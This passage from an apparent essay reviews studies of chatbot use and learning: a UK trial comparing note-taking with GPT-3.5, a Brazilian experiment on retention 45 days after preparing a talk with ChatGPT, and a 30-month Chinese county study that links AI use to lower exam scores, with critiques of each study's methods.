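*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison so far between writing about a text and asking a model about it. Pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven English schools studied two history passages of about 385 words each, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban missile crisis. Every pupil studied one passage with a chatbot running GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the other passage, the researchers randomly assigned some pupils to take notes without the chatbot and the rest to take notes and use the chatbot. Pupils spent 10 to 15 minutes on each passage, and nobody told them to expect a test.

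Three days later, the pupils wrote down all they could remember of each passage. They then answered comprehension questions, which required them to connect parts of the text or work out something it only implied, and finally questions about facts it stated. Each pupil used two methods, so the researchers could compare the same pupil's results under both, and differences in memory between pupils could not favour either method. The table gives the average scores of the 344 pupils in the analysis, out of 405 who took part.

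| Test | Chatbot (184 pupils) | Notes (same pupils) | Chatbot (160 pupils) | Chatbot and notes (same pupils) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, out of 20 | 8.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Comprehension, out of 12 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Free recall, out of 50 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Pupils scored about a fifth higher (roughly 0.4 SD) on facts and comprehension after taking notes than after using the chatbot. Taking notes while using the chatbot was only slightly better than using the chatbot alone (about 0.13 SD), and made no difference to free recall. Plain notes seem to have been clearly better than the combination, but that comparison is less certain because no pupil used both methods.

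Copying may explain why combining notes with the chatbot did so little. Pupils with both tools wrote about as much as pupils who only took notes, around 100 words, but a quarter of them took more than 70% of the three-word sequences in their notes from the chatbot's answers. They also asked it about six questions each, compared with nine when they had only the chatbot. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that pupils should question the chatbot first and then write their notes somewhere they cannot paste. They have not tested this, but pupils would have to choose the words themselves.

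The trial does not show that the chatbot harmed learning, because no group only read the passages, and notes may have helped while the chatbot made no difference. In one of Arnold and colleagues' experiments, undergraduates who took notes with the text in view learned no more than those who highlighted it. If that were also true of these teenagers, they would have done better with a highlighter than with the chatbot, but this is a guess because they differ from undergraduates in age and in how they study.

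The test also favoured notes because it covered only what was in the passage, while nearly half of the pupils' 4,929 messages to the chatbot asked for more detail or background, such as why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela. The researchers raise this point in Schools Week's *Note taking is still king but can AI help kids understand context*. Writers often need such context, so these pupils may have learned something useful that earned them no marks. The pupils were also more used to taking notes than to studying with a model, and a few said they did not know what to ask, perhaps because the passages were not difficult for them. A model might be more useful with a text that pupils cannot follow on their own.

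Among pupils who had tried both notes and the chatbot, 42% preferred the chatbot, 27% preferred notes, and the rest had no preference or were unsure. Pupils found the chatbot easier, more enjoyable and more helpful for understanding the passage, although they later did worse on the passages they had studied with it. Half of the reasons pupils gave for preferring the chatbot alone to the chatbot with notes were that it did the work for them.

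The Middlebury experiment, by contrast, found gains a week later, perhaps because all its students had to write an essay. Most of them therefore got the model's explanations as well as the practice of writing, whereas the English pupils who used only the chatbot got the explanations without the writing. Together, the two trials suggest that asking a model questions is a poor substitute for writing, though it may be a useful addition to it.

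### Forty-five days after preparing a talk

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave 120 business undergraduates at a large Brazilian university two weeks to research a topic in artificial intelligence and prepare a ten-minute talk for a few classmates. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT freely, while the other half had to work without AI, using search engines, textbooks and library databases. After 45 days, Barcaui invited everyone to a session without saying what it was for, and gave them a 20-question multiple-choice test.

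Students who had used ChatGPT answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, and the others answered 68.5% correctly. The gap is 0.68 SD, and the true gap is plausibly between 0.24 and 1.12 SD. The students who had used ChatGPT reported preparing for 3.2 hours, and the others for 5.8 hours.

The students may have learned less because of how they worked with ChatGPT, or because they worked for fewer hours. Barcaui tried to separate the two by adjusting statistically for study time, and about 60% of the gap remained (0.65 points out of 10, down from 1.1). He concludes that shorter hours don't fully explain the harm from ChatGPT. But the two groups' hours hardly overlapped. If the reported averages and spreads are right and the hours follow a bell curve, only about one in ten ChatGPT users studied for more than four and a half hours, and about one in seven of the others studied for less. The adjustment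 therefore depends on a few unusual students and on an assumption about what the rest would have learned with more or less time. The students estimated their own hours, and the published figures are inconsistent. The averages and spreads imply a test statistic of about 10.8 for the difference in hours, but Barcaui reports 4.92.

Another problem is that the test covered every topic, though each student had prepared only one. If there were ten topics with two questions on each, a student who had forgotten her own topic entirely would have lost at most ten percentage points, which is less than the gap between the groups. Part of the gap would then have to come from something else, such as what students learned from each other's talks, what they already knew or chance.

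Thirty-five of the 120 students did not take the test. Almost equal numbers dropped out of each group, which is reassuring, but different kinds of students may have left each one. Barcaui did not check whether students in the group without AI avoided using it. If some of them used ChatGPT, the true difference is probably larger than the one measured.

Barcaui also argues that the ChatGPT users forgot faster. His graph shows both groups starting at 100% and falling to their scores on day 45, but he did not test anyone at the start. The ChatGPT users may instead have known less from the beginning and forgotten at the same rate. The difference matters to a writer because reviewing the material later could help with forgetting, but not with something the writer never understood.

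The trial's clearest finding is therefore that students who could use ChatGPT and decide for themselves how long to work spent less time working and knew less 45 days later.

### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the secondary school pupils in one county in central China. They used a June 2025 survey in which the local education bureau asked pupils when they had first used AI, and did not give anyone AI or take it away. Almost no pupils had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey.

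The education bureau also supplied each pupil's homework scores, monthly closed-book exam scores and, for the oldest pupils in each type of school, entrance exam scores. Pupils collected and handed in their weekend homework on a digital platform that recorded both times. Unlike Barcaui's surprise test, these exams mattered to the pupils, and the entrance exams decided which high school or university they could attend.

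Pupils who use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing the two groups' scores would not be enough to isolate the effect of AI use. Strömberg and colleagues instead used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's scores changed.

1. Take the pupils who first used AI in October 2024, and find their average exam score in September, the month before. Suppose it was 100.
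2. Find the same pupils' average score in April 2025. Suppose it was 81, a fall of 19.
3. Find the change over the same months for pupils who had still not used AI by June 2025. Suppose they went from 99 to 100, a rise of 1.
4. Subtract one change from the other. The estimated effect of starting to use AI is −19 − 1, or −20.
5. Repeat this for every starting month, and average the results for pupils who had been using AI for the same length of time.

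The subtraction removes fixed differences between the groups, such as ability, and anything that affects both, such as an unusually hard exam in April. It does not remove the effect of anything that happened only to the AI users at about the time they started. The method therefore assumes that, without AI, both groups' scores would have moved in parallel. The scores did move in parallel in the ten months before the AI users started, and differed by only about 0.2%.

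Pupils who started using AI late can also serve as a comparison for those who started early, because they went many months without it. Adding them to the comparison group did not change the estimate for the monthly exams.

### What the percentages mean

Strömberg and colleagues rescaled all scores so that 100 is the average for pupils who were not using AI at the time. If that average was 70 marks out of 100 on an exam, a 20% fall means that a typical AI user would have got about 56.

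The effects took time to build up. The table gives the average effect over all the months after pupils started using AI, and the effect once it had fully developed.

| Outcome | Average after starting AI | Full effect | Time to full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +11% | +18% | About 6 months |
| Time per homework assignment | −12 minutes | −19 minutes (about 30%) | About 6 months |
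| Monthly exams | −13% | −20% | About 6 months |
| High school entrance exam | −7% | −24% | About 2 years |
| College entrance exam | −7% | −18% | About 2 years |

The entrance exams cover several years of work, so a pupil who started using AI a few months earlier had learned most of the material without it. The large losses on these exams apply only to pupils who had used AI for two years or more, who were few because AI use stayed low throughout 2023. Summaries often leave this out. In his essay *The 50 Percent Problem* (2026), for example, Benjamin Riley gives 24% and 18% as the fall in students' overall performance. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that by June 2025 AI had lowered the average monthly exam score of all pupils in the county, including non-users, by 9.9%.

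The loss on the monthly exams was 1.4 SD. Gabriel Demombynes of the World Bank, in *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, calls this extraordinarily large for education research and compares it with a trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria, which raised learning by 0.31 SD. The figure is so large partly because it uses each pupil's average mark over seven to nine subjects. Averaging evens out good and bad results, so pupils' averages are closer together than their marks in any one subject, and the same drop in marks equals more standard deviations. The loss in mathematics alone was 22%, or 0.84 SD.

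Strömberg and colleagues see their results as similar in size to those from Turkey, where pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on the exam. The percentages are similar, but the Turkish loss was only about 0.2 SD, so the Chinese pupils lost about four times as much relative to the usual differences between pupils. The two studies therefore agree less closely than the percentages suggest, though a larger loss is not surprising because the Chinese pupils had been using AI for months rather than for a few 90-minute sessions.

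### Pupils who finished fast and pupils who kept their hours

Pupils without AI almost always spent at least 50 minutes on a homework assignment. Those who spent longer usually scored higher on both homework and exams. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with higher homework scores tended to have lower exam scores, so teachers could no longer infer from good homework that a pupil had learned the material.

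Most of the AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest pupils without AI. Their homework scores were about as high as a chatbot's would be on similar questions, but their exam scores were very low. Strömberg and colleagues infer that these pupils were outsourcing their homework. By this definition, 81% of pupils who had used AI for more than five months were outsourcing. Half of those long-term users took less than 45 minutes, which the researchers count as full outsourcing.

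AI users who spent between 50 and 65 minutes on an assignment got about the same exam scores as non-users who took that long. Their homework scores were higher, which suggests they did use AI for it. They had been average pupils before they started using AI, so ability does not explain why their exam scores didn't fall. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that AI reduced the time most pupils spent learning, but not how much they learned in a given time.

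This conclusion is weaker than the estimate of the overall loss. Pupils chose how long to spend on homework, and those who did not cut their time may have had stricter parents or known better how to use AI to learn. Many of them had only recently started using AI, so their losses had not had time to build up. Of all AI users, 42% spent 50 minutes or more, compared with 19% of those who had used AI for over five months. The researchers warn against reading the link between homework time and exam scores as causal.

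The third of pupils with the best scores before AI lost 24% on the monthly exams, compared with 16% for the weakest third. Younger pupils lost more than older ones, and boys lost slightly more than girls. Boys used AI for more hours a week, which explains most of the difference between boys and girls. Pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost about 30%.

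### Could something else explain the losses?

Pupils chose when to start using AI, and something else in their lives might have led them to start and also lowered their scores. Demombynes gives the example of children in parts of China whose parents move away for work. Their schoolwork often suffers, and they might also turn to AI because nobody is at home to help. Strömberg and colleagues answer that scores almost never fall this much for other reasons. Among pupils who were not using AI, only five had scores that fell by more than 20% over six months. Demombynes accepts that such events cannot explain the whole result, but thinks they may have made the estimate slightly too large.

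Pupils also had to remember when they had started, sometimes more than two years later. Teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps, but nobody knows whether they did. If pupils had reported dates that were too late, their scores would have started to fall before the reported date, but this did not happen. Dates that were too early would make the loss appear to develop more slowly, but would not change its eventual size.

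Teachers might have made exams easier as their pupils' work got worse, so the researchers looked at exams that were the same for every school in the county, and found a loss of about 23%. AI users might also have distracted their classmates, but the scores of pupils who never used AI were unrelated to how many of their classmates did.

The results for different subjects are harder to explain. Pupils lost most in the social sciences (27%), particularly politics and geography, followed by the sciences and mathematics (22%), English (17%) and Chinese (9%). Yet they most often reported using AI for mathematics (66%) and English (55%), and only 30 to 40% used it for each of the other subjects. If the losses came only from outsourcing homework in each subject, they should have been largest in mathematics and English. Pupils may have lost the habit of working on their own, which would affect every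 subject, or some of the loss may come from something other than AI. Homework may also matter more in subjects where pupils have to memorise a lot.

There are no chat logs showing what the pupils asked for, so outsourcing is only inferred from their time and scores. The researchers also have no separate figures for essays. Much of the homework was probably exercises with right answers, which give pupils practice in recalling a method or a fact. Chinese is probably the subject closest to essay writing, and the loss there was the smallest, though still considerable. Blogging about an unfamiliar subject is also very different from weekend homework, because the blogger chose the subject and nobody marks the result.

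### What the saved time was worth

The pupils in China saved two to three hours a week on their main homework. They spent 42 to 44 hours a week studying, mostly in class, so they gave up only 5 or 6% of their study time. If they learned equally from every hour, a cut of that size could not have lowered their exam scores by 20%.

Strömberg and colleagues offer two explanations. First, homework makes pupils recall and apply what they have been taught, which reviews of study methods rank among the most effective kinds of practice. Pupils who skip it may also be less prepared to learn from the next lesson. Second, pupils may have outsourced more than the researchers could see, such as weekday homework and exercises in class. Either way, the hours they gave up were probably worth more than the average hour. Similarly, Daniel would have worked out the paradox in the hour he saved on one paragraph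 of his article.

This helps to settle an argument that followed the study. According to Riley, Blake Richards, a neuroscience and machine-learning researcher at Google, argued that pupils with AI did as well as others or better once their study time is taken into account. Riley objects that this adjustment removes the main finding, because studying less was largely why the pupils learned less. For a school deciding whether to worry about AI, Riley is right, because the harm is real even if it comes through lost study time. Few pupils kept their old hours. Strömberg told Riley that among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, only four ever spent more than 65 minutes on their homework.

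Richards's comparison is more useful to a writer who can decide to work as long as before. It suggests that he may lose little by using a model if he does. But the pupils who kept working as long as before chose to do so, and they did no better on exams than pupils without AI. Riley takes this as a sign that AI did not help them, although a small benefit could be hard to see in this kind of comparison.

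The shorter trials that found gains, such as the Middlebury experiment, mostly fixed the study time or controlled how the AI behaved. Strömberg and colleagues also mention a Harvard experiment in which physics students learned more in less time with a specially designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class. So saving time doesn't always reduce learning, at least when the tool makes students do the thinking and the students are highly motivated. In China, pupils had access to free tutoring tools, but most preferred general chatbots that gave them the answers.

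Strömberg and colleagues think short experiments underestimate how much AI harms learning, because the pupils lost little in the first month and much more by the sixth. Part of the delay came from pupils learning how to outsource their work, which a single laboratory session would not capture.

Longer use does not always lead to a loss. Economists at UMass Amherst compared a class that could use AI with one that could not and found no measurable difference in exam scores or final grades, although the students with AI spent less time on homework and exam preparation. Those students used AI in longer sessions, edited its output and learned to catch its mistakes. With only two classes, a difference between the students or the teaching could hide a modest loss or gain.

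The loss in China may also be shrinking. Five months after starting to use AI, pupils had lost about 25% on the monthly exams in early 2023 and about 16% in June 2025. The earliest users' losses shrank over the same period, so the change does not come only from different pupils taking up AI. Pupils or teachers may have adapted, though the study cannot show how. Riley is less hopeful, because the AI agents now marketed to students can complete whole assignments, while a chatbot at least requires a student to ask it something.
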